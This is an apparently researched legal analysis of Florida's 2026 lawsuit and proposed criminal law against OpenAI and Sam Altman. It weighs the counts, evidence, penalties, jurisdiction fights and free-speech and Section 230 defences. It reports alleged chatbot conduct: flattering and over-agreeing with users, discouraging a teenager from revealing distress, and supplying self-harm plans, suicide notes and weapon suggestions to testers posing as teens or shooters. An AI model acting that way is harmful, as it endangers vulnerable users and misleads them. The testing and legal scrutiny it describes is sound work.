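The proposal would address one of the two difficulties in the OpenAI investigation. If the law attributed a chatbot's words to the company behind it, prosecutors could treat the replies as the company's conduct and would no longer need to find an employee who had helped the gunman. Proving guilt would still depend on the missing rule about the company's state of mind.

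If the legislature required proof that the company intended the crime or knew it was coming, the law would add little in a case like the FSU shooting. Prosecutors would still need evidence that someone at OpenAI understood what Ikner was planning, and the new penalties would matter only in the rare case where they had it.

A law that required no guilty state of mind would close the gap completely, but it would also make a company guilty of a crime whenever its chatbot helped an offender, however careful its engineers had been. Companies might respond by refusing many harmless questions or watching their users more closely, as *Reason* and Volokh feared. They would also have a good chance of defeating the law in court, since judges are reluctant to allow serious criminal punishment without fault, especially where the alleged offence is providing information.

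Recklessness would be a more workable standard. The state would have to prove that a company knew its chatbot was likely to help people plan violence and consciously failed to take reasonable precautions. That would fit the questions Uthmeier says he is asking about what executives knew and why they chose certain designs. Prosecutors would still need internal documents, but they would no longer have to show that anyone at the company knew about a particular attacker. The legislature would also have to decide how much the chatbot must have contributed to the crime. Otherwise, a company could argue, as OpenAI does now, that the chatbot's answers were available elsewhere.

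A duty to report credible threats, similar to the one in the Gree case, would be narrower, and companies would know in advance what they had to do. Uthmeier's proposal, as he described it, did not include one. The duty would have helped in the FSU case only if OpenAI had detected the threat in time, and legislators would have to define a credible threat carefully so that companies did not send the police large numbers of false alarms.

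None of these versions could apply to the FSU or University of South Florida killings, because the US Constitution forbids states to punish conduct under a criminal law passed afterwards. For those deaths, which prompted the proposal, Uthmeier would have to rely on existing criminal law or on the civil lawsuit he had filed in June. CBS News reported that legislators would not consider the proposal before the regular session in March 2027 unless someone called a special session.

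## Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, June 2026

On 1 June 2026, with the criminal investigation still open, Uthmeier's department sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in the state circuit court for Highlands County, in rural central Florida. The Florida Attorney General's 83-page *Complaint* (2026) makes ten legal claims against five OpenAI companies, and nine of the claims are also against Altman. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* described it as the first lawsuit by a state over ChatGPT's alleged failings, although other plaintiffs, including bereaved families, had filed more than 20.

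None of the ten counts relies on a law written for AI. Four are brought under FDUTPA, the state's consumer-protection law, and the other six rest mainly on the law of negligence, defective products, fraud and public nuisance. The state did not sue under its 2023 privacy act or its 2024 law on children's social media accounts. Both carry penalties five times as large as FDUTPA's but may not cover ChatGPT. In *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that supports the suit, saw it as proof that "No law has an AI exemption".

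Florida's central allegation is that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing that it was neither. The state's lawyers begin with a screenshot of OpenAI's page for parents, which describes the company's controls as "Built with safety in mind", and respond, "Not so." They also cite a company post claiming that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", an advertisement showing ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, and Altman's promotion of GPT-5 as a pocket-sized team of experts with doctorates.

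The lawyers claim first-hand knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. They allege everything else "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it to be true. Early in a case, a judge generally assumes that the alleged facts are true and considers whether the conduct described would break the law. The state would have to prove the facts later, and it has asked for a jury.

### The four consumer-protection counts

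In Count I, Florida accuses OpenAI and Altman of unfair practices. Florida courts have two competing tests for unfairness, and the state argues that the conduct is unfair under both. It lists ten practices, including offering ChatGPT to children without checking their ages or asking their parents, making tips on self-harm and mass murder readily available, encouraging compulsive use, and releasing models without adequate safety testing.

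Under the stricter test, the state must show that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the harm. Its lawyers argue that people could not protect themselves because OpenAI made no effort to tell them about the dangers. OpenAI could reply that the dangers were publicly known, since the state's lawyers cite dozens of news stories about them. The lawyers also rely on "widespread reporting" to show that OpenAI must have known that young children used ChatGPT. An adult could have read the same stories, but a ten-year-old probably would not have, so the count looks stronger for children.

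In Count II, probably the weakest of the four, the state calls much the same conduct unconscionable. Under the Florida Supreme Court decision its lawyers quote, the state must prove both that consumers had no meaningful choice and that the contract terms unreasonably favoured the company. ChatGPT's take-it-or-leave-it terms of use, which no child could realistically negotiate, are some evidence of a lack of choice. To show that the terms were unreasonable, the lawyers point to misleading safety claims and weak safeguards, but they do not quote any unfair term.

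Count III, deception, fits the facts better. The state does not have to prove that anyone intended to mislead, only that OpenAI was likely to mislead reasonable consumers to their detriment. Its lawyers allege that OpenAI:

- falsely presented ChatGPT as safe;
- overstated its ability to carry out complex tasks;
- gave it a human manner through first-person pronouns and emotional language;
- claimed adequate safety testing while undermining it for profit; and
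- failed to warn users of the dangers.

Some of these statements are easier to test than others. OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission" is vague, and courts often treat vague boasts as opinion. Whether ChatGPT keeps teenagers safe "by default" is closer to a factual question, because the state can examine what happens when a teenager opens it with the standard settings. The lawyers also object that the advertisements did not mention ChatGPT's errors. OpenAI could respond by citing any warnings that users saw in ChatGPT itself, and the court would have to decide whether those corrected the impression the advertising gave.

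Count IV concerns the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires online services to notify parents and obtain their verifiable consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. Online services must also let parents review the data and refuse further use. The state alleges that OpenAI does none of this. It says that ChatGPT collects data as soon as someone starts typing, even without an account, and that a child who opens an account can enter a false date of birth.

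COPPA applies only to services that are directed to children or have "actual knowledge" that they are collecting a child's personal information. Florida's lawyers rely on actual knowledge, which they infer largely from press coverage of children using chatbots. At one point they describe the rule as applying when a company knows that children under 13 use its service, but the statute, which they quote later, requires knowledge that the company "is collecting personal information from a child". OpenAI can argue that a general awareness of young users does not meet that standard. The state would have a much better case if it found company records identifying particular users as children, or conversations in which users gave their age and OpenAI kept the data anyway.

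### Why the state disclaimed every federal claim

Florida brings the action "exclusively under the laws of the State of Florida." It says twice that it is not suing under the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), and it disclaims any passage that a court might read as a federal claim. It can still use COPPA because the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA) treats a breach of any law against unfair or deceptive practices as a breach of FDUTPA. If OpenAI broke the federal children's privacy rules, it also broke Florida's consumer law, and the state can seek Florida's penalties and an injunction from a Florida judge.

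The disclaimer is probably meant to keep the case in state court in Highlands County. A defendant can usually remove a case to federal court if the plaintiff makes a claim under federal law. COPPA lets state attorneys general enforce it directly, but only in federal court, so by suing under Florida law alone, Uthmeier gave up the option of enforcing COPPA directly.

OpenAI removed the case to federal court, arguing that the references to COPPA raised questions of federal law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The state replied that the alleged COPPA violations were only one of several theories behind its consumer claims. In September, the federal judge sent the case back to state court, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). A state judge will still have to interpret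 COPPA to decide Count IV.

### Negligence, defective products, fraud and nuisance

Count V, negligence, requires the state to prove that the defendants owed a duty of care, breached it, and so caused foreseeable damage. The state alleges that OpenAI failed to design a safe product, test it adequately, or warn of its risks. Count VI, gross negligence, requires a conscious disregard of a serious danger and can lead to punitive damages. On this count, the state alleges that OpenAI ignored its own scientists and that Altman pushed out GPT-4o without enough safety review.

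Causation will be difficult to prove where a user went on to kill someone. A civil court must decide whether OpenAI could have foreseen the crime and whether the killer's own decision relieves the company of responsibility, though the state need not prove that OpenAI wanted the killing to happen, as prosecutors would in a murder case. The state must also show that it is the right plaintiff. FDUTPA expressly lets it sue for consumers' actual damages, but negligence law has no similar provision, and the state's lawyers simply assert that the attorney general may bring such claims when the public interest requires. OpenAI could argue that the injured people, or their families, should sue for their own losses, as many have.

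Counts VII and VIII, for strict liability, would treat ChatGPT as a defective product. The state would have to prove that the design was unreasonably dangerous and caused harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026) notes that this doctrine traditionally covers physical goods, and predicts that courts across the country will test whether it also covers AI software. If courts decide that it does, businesses that build ChatGPT or similar models into their own products could be liable too, because product liability law can also apply to distributors and component makers.

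The state argues that the design was defective on two grounds. The first is that ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to volunteer suggestions about self-harm or violence. The Florida Supreme Court endorsed this consumer-expectations approach in 2015, in the asbestos case *Aubin v. Union Carbide*. The second ground is that the design's risks outweigh its benefits and that OpenAI could have chosen a safer one. The state's lawyers describe the safer design only briefly, suggesting that OpenAI could have left out "the harm-causing features" and kept the safety research teams that it dissolved. Keeping a research team is a management decision, not a product design. Other parts of the complaint include more concrete options, such as checking ages or turning off by default the memory feature that carries personal details between conversations.

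In its failure-to-warn claim, Florida alleges that OpenAI never told users that ChatGPT might suggest self-harm or violence, or could cause addiction in teenagers. The state's best evidence of what OpenAI knew is the 2023 GPT-4 technical report, in which the company acknowledged that the model might give "advice on committing crimes" when a user entered an unsafe request. OpenAI could present the same report as a published warning, though few parents would have read it.

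Count IX, fraudulent misrepresentation, is the only count not brought against Altman. Fraud generally requires a false statement of material fact, knowledge that it was false, intent that someone act on it, and injury to a person who did. Florida bases the count on OpenAI's claims about teenage safety. It alleges that the company "has known, or should have known" that the claims were false, but "should have known" describes carelessness, which would not normally be enough for fraud. Florida would also need to find parents or teenagers in the state who relied on those claims and came to harm, and it hasn't named any.

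The last count, public nuisance, lets the state ask a court to end an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. Factory smoke over a town is a typical example. Florida argues that the conduct alleged in the other nine counts, taken together, endangers public health, safety and peace throughout the state, and that OpenAI should pay to remedy the harm. States and cities have used this theory against opioid companies. Many companies settled, but the Oklahoma Supreme Court overturned a judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021 because it did not think nuisance law should cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product. OpenAI is likely to make a similar argument, though the Oklahoma decision does not bind Florida courts.

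### Altman's alleged personal liability

An executive can be liable for a company's wrongs if he personally takes part in them, but not merely because he runs the company. The Florida Attorney General therefore alleges that Altman chose which ChatGPT features went into production, directed its safety policies, and approved the conduct at issue. FDUTPA's penalty clause supports this approach because it covers "any agent or employee" of a company as well as the company itself, according to the Florida Senate's *2023 Florida Statutes* (2023).

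The most specific allegation concerns GPT-4o, which could process text, images and sound. In early 2024, the lawyers say, OpenAI learned that Google was about to release a new model and moved its own launch to the day before. They say it then cut months of necessary testing to one week. When safety staff asked for more time, Altman allegedly overruled them. One employee later said that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. If documents or witnesses confirm this account, the state could connect Altman's own decision to a model that people used in Florida.

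Florida's lawyers also allege that Altman promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on the long-term control of AI, but that the team received 1% or 2%. They further allege that in December 2022 he told the board a safety panel had approved features of GPT-4 that it had not approved. If true, these claims would help to show that Altman knew about safety problems and misled colleagues about them. The state would still have to connect the claims to what Florida's consumers saw or suffered.

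Much of the rest of the complaint is about Altman's character. The state's lawyers cite disputes at the start-up investor Y Combinator and at Loopt, his first company, where they say employees twice tried to remove him. They draw heavily on a New Yorker article from April 2026 and quote a board member who described "almost a sociopathic lack of concern" for the consequences of deceiving people. OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023 for not being candid, then reinstated him within days. But a court will not normally infer that someone misled consumers because he misled a board, and an old dispute over how many people used Loopt is not evidence about ChatGPT.

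Altman lives in California, so the state must also show that a Florida court has jurisdiction over him. In deciding this, Florida courts generally disregard what an out-of-state executive did solely on the company's behalf, except in cases of fraud or other intentional misconduct. The state's lawyers argue that Altman personally directed conduct that reached Floridians and benefited from it. OpenAI could remain in the case even if a judge dismissed him.

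### What the evidence can show about ChatGPT in 2026

Florida's lawyers link GPT-4o to five of the people described in the complaint, including Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew that model in February 2026, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* (2026), and by the time of the lawsuit its leading model was GPT-5.5. Evidence about GPT-4o remains relevant to penalties, which punish past conduct. FDUTPA generally gives the state four years to sue, and ChatGPT was less than four years old. A judge considering an injunction will want to know more about the current product.

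To show that ChatGPT is unreliable, the state cites an international study, published by the BBC in October 2025, which found that AI assistants misrepresented the news in about 45% of their answers. The result is good evidence that such tools were making frequent mistakes in 2025, when OpenAI was promoting ChatGPT for research. However, the 45% figure combines ChatGPT with other chatbots, so it is not ChatGPT's own error rate. The study also predates GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and it covers only questions about the news, so it doesn't show how accurate chatbots are at other tasks, such as checking a spreadsheet.

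On medical advice, the lawyers cite a 2026 randomised study in which members of the public who used AI, including ChatGPT, reached the wrong diagnosis as often as people who worked it out for themselves. This supports the claim that OpenAI oversold ChatGPT as a health aid, but equal error rates do not show that using it made people worse off on average. Individual answers could still be dangerous. When two participants described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, only one was correctly told to seek emergency care.

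The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran the most direct test of ChatGPT's behaviour with children. Its researchers posed as teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting or self-injury. ChatGPT also wrote suicide notes for an invented 13-year-old. The group published its results in August 2025, a month before OpenAI introduced parental controls. The results show that the safeguards of the time failed in realistic conversations, but the state would need to repeat the test to show that ChatGPT's safeguards still fail.

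Much of the other research on teenagers concerns chatbots in general. Andrew Clark, a Boston University psychiatrist, found that chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her room for a month 90% of the time, but the lawyers do not separate ChatGPT's answers from those of other chatbots. A Drexel University study found signs of addiction in teenagers' online posts about companion chatbots. Teenagers who post about a problem are more likely to have one, so the study can describe dependence but cannot measure how common it is. In another example, a chatbot encouraged a supposed teenager who was hearing voices to take a trip into the woods, but the lawyers do not say it was ChatGPT.

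In a four-week MIT Media Lab study of ChatGPT, participants who spent more time using the chatbot each day were lonelier and socialised less. Heavy use might have caused the loneliness, or lonely people might have used it more.

The evidence for "cognitive decline" is weaker than the term suggests. In another MIT study, people who wrote essays with AI showed less brain activity, and 83% could not remember a passage they had just written. They may have put less effort into the task, and the results do not establish lasting damage. A study by Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft relied on workers' own reports of how hard they had thought. Both studies give reason for concern about learning, particularly for children, but a jury would need more evidence to find that ChatGPT had harmed Florida teenagers' minds.

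For the deaths and shootings, the state relies on excerpts from chats. If authentic, they are the strongest evidence of what ChatGPT wrote. In Raine's case, they include replies that discouraged him from letting others see signs of his distress. But the state's lawyers took many of the excerpts from families' lawsuits, including one by the widow of a man killed at Florida State University, so some of the complaint repeats other people's allegations. A selection of terrible conversations also cannot show how often ChatGPT gives such replies, or whether a death would have happened without them.

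The same caution applies to the 47,000 conversations that the Washington Post analysed in November 2025. The lawyers quote several conspiracy theories from them, including one about the Holocaust, but do not say how many conversations contained similar theories. They also cite the newspaper's finding that ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". Many of the "yes" answers may have been correct or responded to simple requests for help.

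The evidence is better that ChatGPT was too agreeable, or sycophantic. A former OpenAI safety researcher studied the chats of Allan Brooks, who had come to believe that he had made a historic mathematical discovery. ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. OpenAI admitted in April 2025 that GPT-4o had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". This admission helps to prove that ChatGPT was sycophantic, but it does not prove the further allegation that OpenAI deliberately designed it that way to collect training data and sell subscriptions.

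The most recent test in the complaint comes from the magazine *Mother Jones*. A reporter pretended to be planning a mass shooting and published the results in May 2026, less than a month before the state sued. When the reporter, using a free account, asked a question that referred to school shootings, ChatGPT suggested that a particular rifle "could be a great choice for your needs." One reporter's experience cannot establish a failure rate, but it suggests that the problem persisted after GPT-4o.

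FDUTPA may help the state use some of this material at trial. Courts usually exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. The act lets the state supplement other evidence with trustworthy hearsay if it cannot reasonably obtain anything better. But the version of the act published by the Florida Senate also requires the state to give the other side the name and address of whoever made the statement. The state would therefore have to identify the unnamed insiders in the New Yorker article before using their remarks this way. OpenAI's internal records, which the state can demand as the lawsuit proceeds, would probably be more useful than any of the articles.

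### How large the penalties could be

The state seeks up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of FDUTPA. It alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, including "tens of thousands" under 13, but gives no source for either figure. If the state proved one wilful violation for each of 10,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $100 million.

That sum depends on counting one violation per child. The penalty clause sets a maximum for "each such violation" but does not specify how to count them. A court could count one violation for each of OpenAI's general practices, however many people it affected, or one for each user or even each conversation. These illustrations show how enormously the possible totals differ.

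| What counts as one violation | Assumed number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each practice listed in Count I | 10 | $100,000 |
| Each user under 13 | 10,000 | $100 million |
| Each user under 13 | 50,000 | $500 million |
| Each conversation with a user under 13 | 1 million | $10 billion |
| Each Florida user of any age | 2 million | $20 billion |

Even the smallest figure may be too high, because two of the ten practices alleged in Count I differ by a single word. One is OpenAI's failure to require "adequate" age verification, and the other is its failure to require "any".

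Uthmeier told reporters that OpenAI and Altman could be liable for "potentially up to billions of dollars" in penalties, NPR reported. If the court counted each child once, the children's data claim would fall short of $1 billion, which requires 100,000 violations, more than the "tens of thousands" of children alleged. To reach that amount, Uthmeier would need to include older users or persuade the court to count several violations for each child. The state bases several counts on much the same conduct, so OpenAI would probably object that this punishes it more than once for a single act.

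The number could also be hard to prove. The state says OpenAI does not verify ages, which suggests the company may have no reliable list of its youngest users. Both sides might have to rely on surveys or statistical estimates. The state must also show that the violations were wilful, although the act's "should have known" standard makes that easier.

The figures in the table are maximums. A judge could award much less, or waive the penalty if OpenAI has already compensated the people it injured. Any penalty would go into the state's general funds. The demand for more than $50,000 near the start of the complaint is a formality that establishes the circuit court's authority to hear the case, not an estimate of what the state expects to win.

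### The other remedies, and OpenAI's response

Uthmeier wanted OpenAI to pay "by opening up their checkbook" and to add parental controls to ChatGPT, Law360 reported. Besides penalties, the state seeks damages, repayment to consumers, the surrender of profits, and its legal costs. It wants some damages tripled and also seeks punitive damages. FDUTPA's section on the state's remedies mentions only actual damages, so triple or punitive damages would probably have to come from the other counts. If OpenAI shows that a violation was a genuine error that occurred despite reasonable precautions, the state can recover under that section only what the company gained from the violation.

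The state also asks the court to declare ChatGPT's marketing and distribution in Florida a public nuisance, and to issue permanent injunctions. These would forbid OpenAI and Altman to:

- continue the practices that violate FDUTPA or the nuisance laws;
- misrepresent ChatGPT's risks or fail to warn of them; and
- collect or process data from children under 13 without following COPPA's main requirements, including notice to parents and verifiable consent.

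Only the order on children's data specifies what OpenAI would have to do. Because the state complains that ChatGPT collects data even from people without accounts, OpenAI might have to check the age of every visitor in Florida, including adults, or stop keeping what anonymous users type. An order to end practices such as designing "a dangerous product" would be much harder to follow, and a judge would probably insist on clearer terms. The June complaint did not ask the court to halt new models. Uthmeier sought a temporary injunction in a separate motion on 28 September, according to Digital Policy Alert.

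OpenAI's public response did not address each allegation individually. Spokeswoman Kayla Wood expressed sympathy for families who had lost children and said the company believed that minors "need significant protection". She told NPR that OpenAI had built a more protective version of ChatGPT for minors, a tool that predicts users' ages, and controls for parents. Users get the protective version by default when the company is unsure of their age. According to WZID, OpenAI said its models had repeatedly encouraged the alleged gunmen in two shootings cited in the lawsuit to seek real-world support.

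OpenAI's description of its safeguards does not directly contradict the state's claim that ChatGPT has no age verification, because predicting a user's age is different from verifying it. The lawyers never mention the prediction tool, though it bears on several counts. It could help OpenAI show that it took reasonable care. But if the tool identified users as probably under 13 and OpenAI kept collecting their data without asking their parents, it could help the state prove that OpenAI knew they were under 13.

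## OpenAI's defences and the dispute over which court should hear the case, July to October 2026

OpenAI's first reported move in the state's lawsuit came on 2 July 2026, when it moved the case from the Highlands County court to the federal court in Fort Pierce, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT as...* (2026). A defendant can make this kind of transfer, called removal, without first asking a judge. A plaintiff who objects must ask the federal judge to send the case back, which is called a remand. Florida asked for a remand on 10 July.

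### Why each side cared about the court

State and federal courts would both have applied Florida law to the ten counts, and both are bound by the First Amendment, but they differ in how much a plaintiff must allege at the start. Federal judges disregard bare conclusions and ask whether the remaining facts make a claim plausible. Florida's courts have not adopted that test, and generally let a claim proceed if the plaintiff alleges facts covering each legal element of the claim. The easier standard helps the state because many of its allegations about OpenAI's internal decisions rest on "information and belief".

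Florida's appeal courts also have final authority over what Florida law means. A federal judge has to predict how they would rule, and federal judges are often reluctant to extend a state's law to something new. OpenAI would probably welcome that caution on questions such as whether software counts as a product. The state had also demanded a jury, which would be drawn from Highlands County in state court and from a wider area in federal court.

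Uthmeier had recently lost twice in federal court in a similar case he had brought against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, over Florida's limits on children's social media accounts. In August 2025, Judge Mark Walker refused to return that case to state court and, in a separate ruling, denied the state a temporary injunction because he thought the law was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Bid to Ban Kids From Snapchat Blocked by Federal Court* (2025). The state appealed, arguing that the case belonged in state court, as Minsky (2025) reported in *Fla. Urges 11th Circ. To Remand Snap Inc. Suit To State Court*.

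New Mexico, by contrast, kept its own state-law case against Meta out of federal court. A jury there imposed a $375 million penalty, and in August 2026 the state won an order for a further $567 million to remedy a public nuisance, Tom's Hardware reported. The two cases involved different laws and evidence, so the choice of court may not have decided either result. The New Mexico order is still an example of how much money a state court can award on a nuisance claim like Florida's.

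Florida's lawyers called the arguments for moving the case to federal court "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accused OpenAI of trying only to delay it, as Mealey's reported in *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026). They asked the federal court to make the company pay their costs and legal fees, according to WQCS. Both sides had finished their written arguments by 31 July, but the judge did not rule until September.

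### Does a Florida claim built on COPPA belong in federal court?

Federal courts can hear a dispute under state law if the parties are citizens of different states and enough money is at stake. OpenAI could not use this rule because a state government is not a citizen of any state. The company therefore needed a question of federal law, and it relied on Count IV, the FDUTPA claim based on COPPA, the federal children's privacy law. If one count belongs in federal court, the judge can usually hear related state claims too, so Count IV could have allowed the other nine counts to be heard there.

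The state had disclaimed any federal claim, but under the Supreme Court's decision in *Gunn v. Minton* (2013), a claim created by state law can still belong in federal court if it meets four conditions. The claim must necessarily raise a federal issue, the parties must actually dispute that issue, the issue must be substantial, and a federal court must be able to hear it without upsetting the division of work that Congress intended between federal and state courts.

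Count IV raises a federal issue because a judge cannot decide it without interpreting COPPA. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI also argued that applying COPPA to "artificial intelligence research services" was a novel question. Novelty helps to show a real dispute, but state judges decide new questions of federal law fairly often, and under *Gunn* an issue is substantial only if it matters to the federal system as a whole.

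The last condition was a further obstacle because many states' consumer laws borrow standards from federal law. If borrowing were enough, many ordinary consumer cases would move to federal court. The Supreme Court refused to allow a similar move in *Merrell Dow v. Thompson* (1986), where families sued a drug company under state law and used a breach of federal labelling rules as evidence of negligence. OpenAI had a better argument than the drug company in one respect. Congress lets states enforce COPPA directly, but only in federal court, so OpenAI could accuse Florida of avoiding that rule. Florida could answer that it was seeking only the remedies in its own consumer law.

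Judge Aileen Cannon, whom President Trump appointed in 2020, sent the case back to state court. According to a Mealey's report of 10 September, she ruled that her court had no jurisdiction over state consumer-protection claims based on a violation of federal law, and that "complete preemption" did not apply. The remand covered the claims against both Altman and the company (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

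Complete preemption is a rare doctrine under which Congress has replaced state law in an area so thoroughly that any claim there counts as federal, even if the plaintiff brings it under state law. Ordinary preemption is a defence that defendants can raise in state court, so OpenAI can still argue in Highlands County that COPPA displaces Count IV. COPPA forbids states to impose liability that is "inconsistent" with it. Florida's best reply is *Jones v. Google*, in which a federal appeals court in California held that state claims are not inconsistent with COPPA if they are based on conduct that COPPA also prohibits. That decision doesn't bind Florida's courts, but its reasoning fits Count IV, which would require OpenAI to do only what COPPA already requires.

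Anthropic, another AI company, lost a comparable argument in March 2026. Reddit had sued it under state law for using Reddit users' posts to train AI models, and Anthropic argued that federal copyright law displaced the claims. A federal court in California disagreed and returned the case to state court, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026).

A party generally cannot appeal a federal judge's decision to remand a case for lack of jurisdiction, so Cannon's ruling probably settled where the case would be heard. By 28 September the state's lawyers had returned to the Highlands County court to request a temporary injunction, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026).

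### What OpenAI has argued, and in which cases

Cannon decided only which court should hear the case, not whether OpenAI had broken the law. Until then, OpenAI's reported court arguments in the state's case were about jurisdiction. It made its arguments on free speech, foreseeability and causation in lawsuits brought by private plaintiffs, several of them over the Florida State University (FSU) shooting.

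Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the shooting, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in the federal court in Tallahassee on 10 May 2026. Her claims also rest on state law, but she lives in South Carolina, so she could use the rule on citizens of different states to sue in federal court. According to News4JAX (2026), she accuses OpenAI of negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, wrongful death and negligent entrustment, which usually means handing a dangerous object, such as a car or a gun, to someone likely to misuse it. Elizabeth Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), from another federal suit over the shooting, also names Altman as a defendant.

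In late September, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's suit over the shooting. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, Law360 reported. In October, Joshi told the court that the First Amendment did not protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Her filing suggests that OpenAI had raised free speech as a defence.

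OpenAI has disputed causation most directly in California, where Adam Raine's parents are suing the company over his suicide. It reportedly also relied on Section 230 there. The argument that a chatbot is a service and not a product has been tested mainly in a Florida case against another company, Character Technologies.

### Is a chatbot's answer protected speech?

The First Amendment limits courts as well as legislatures. A court order to pay damages for publishing something is a government penalty on speech, even when a private person brought the suit. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT's answers deserve the same protection as a book, because its developers made choices about how the model should respond and its users have a right to receive information. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, after Joshi sued, OpenAI again said the facts ChatGPT gave were publicly available. A library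 book with the same facts about handguns would almost certainly be protected.

A federal court in Florida was the first to consider the question. Megan Garcia, who later spoke in support of DeSantis's AI bill, had sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over her son's suicide. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court for central Florida refused to dismiss Garcia's main claims on free-speech grounds. The title of the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), overstates the ruling. Conway was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage, but she left the question open and let the company rely on its users' free-speech rights.

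Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quoted Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, calling the decision a "punt". Character Technologies wanted an immediate appeal. The free-speech group FIRE (2025) filed a brief supporting it, and CDT and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), another digital-rights group, filed one together the same day (EFF and CDT, 2025). They feared that if chatbot output had no protection, a government could ban chatbots for expressing views it disliked. In July 2025, Conway refused to allow the appeal, according to slides from George Mason University (2026). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

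Joshi's case could survive even if chatbot output is speech, since some speech loses its protection because of what it does. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a murderer followed it. *Rice* is a limited precedent for Joshi because the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the ruling, that it intended to help criminals, while she accuses OpenAI of carelessness. Her argument is stronger if she focuses on safety features that OpenAI failed to build, such as a system for sending dangerous conversations to a human reviewer, because a missing feature doesn't express anything. OpenAI could respond that such a feature would still work by examining what people say.

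Florida is less vulnerable to this defence than Joshi. The Constitution does not protect misleading advertising, so the state could pursue its claim that OpenAI oversold ChatGPT's safety even if every answer ChatGPT gave were protected. Collecting a ten-year-old's data without asking a parent is not obviously speech. The defence matters more for the counts about what ChatGPT told users, including parts of the unfairness and nuisance claims.

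Families of victims of the February 2026 shooting in British Columbia have also sued OpenAI. In *US suits against OpenAI over Canada mass shooting face First Amendment hurdle*, Miller (2026) thought their cases could give American courts a chance to settle the question.

### Does Section 230 apply?

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider". If someone posts a libel on a social network, the victim can generally sue the author but not the network. The protection does not apply if the service is responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing the content.

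A chatbot maker can argue that its model only responds to a user's request by rearranging material that other people wrote. On that view, ChatGPT resembles a search engine, and Ikner received the material he requested. The argument is strongest when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word.

In her complaint, Joshi tried to answer OpenAI's claim to immunity under Section 230 in advance. She argues that ChatGPT communicates actively with its users and does not merely store what others have written, and that OpenAI is responsible for creating and developing the information it uses to train the model. Her first argument is much stronger. OpenAI did not write most of the text it trained ChatGPT on, but ChatGPT composes new sentences, and no outside author wrote the reply that Ikner received. During a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might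 fall outside Section 230 for a similar reason.

OpenAI would also find it awkward to combine a Section 230 defence with a First Amendment one. Its free-speech argument is stronger if ChatGPT's answers reflect the company's own expressive choices, but Section 230 covers only information from someone else. A federal appeals court ruled against TikTok in 2024, reasoning that if the platform's recommendations were its own expression, Section 230 did not protect them. A company can still make both arguments in the alternative, or avoid some of the conflict by basing its free-speech case on its users' rights. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's case.

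### A product or a service?

Strict liability, under which even a careful manufacturer can be liable, developed around physical goods, and courts have traditionally refused to apply it to services or ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the book's information was not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable. A chatbot maker could argue that bad advice from its model is not a product either.

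In Garcia's case, Conway treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned the app's design, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in it. Garcia could therefore sue over the lack of proper age checks, for example. The ruling doesn't bind the Highlands County judge, and Conway made it before either side had presented evidence, but it is the most relevant decision from a court in Florida.

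Joshi's claims fall on both sides of Conway's line. She alleges that ChatGPT told Ikner that a Glock pistol has no safety catch, which looks like accurate information. She also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT without the ability to "connect the dots" across his conversations, which looks like a design defect. Florida's complaint is similarly mixed, and its objections to missing age checks and the memory feature fit Conway's approach better than its objections to particular answers.

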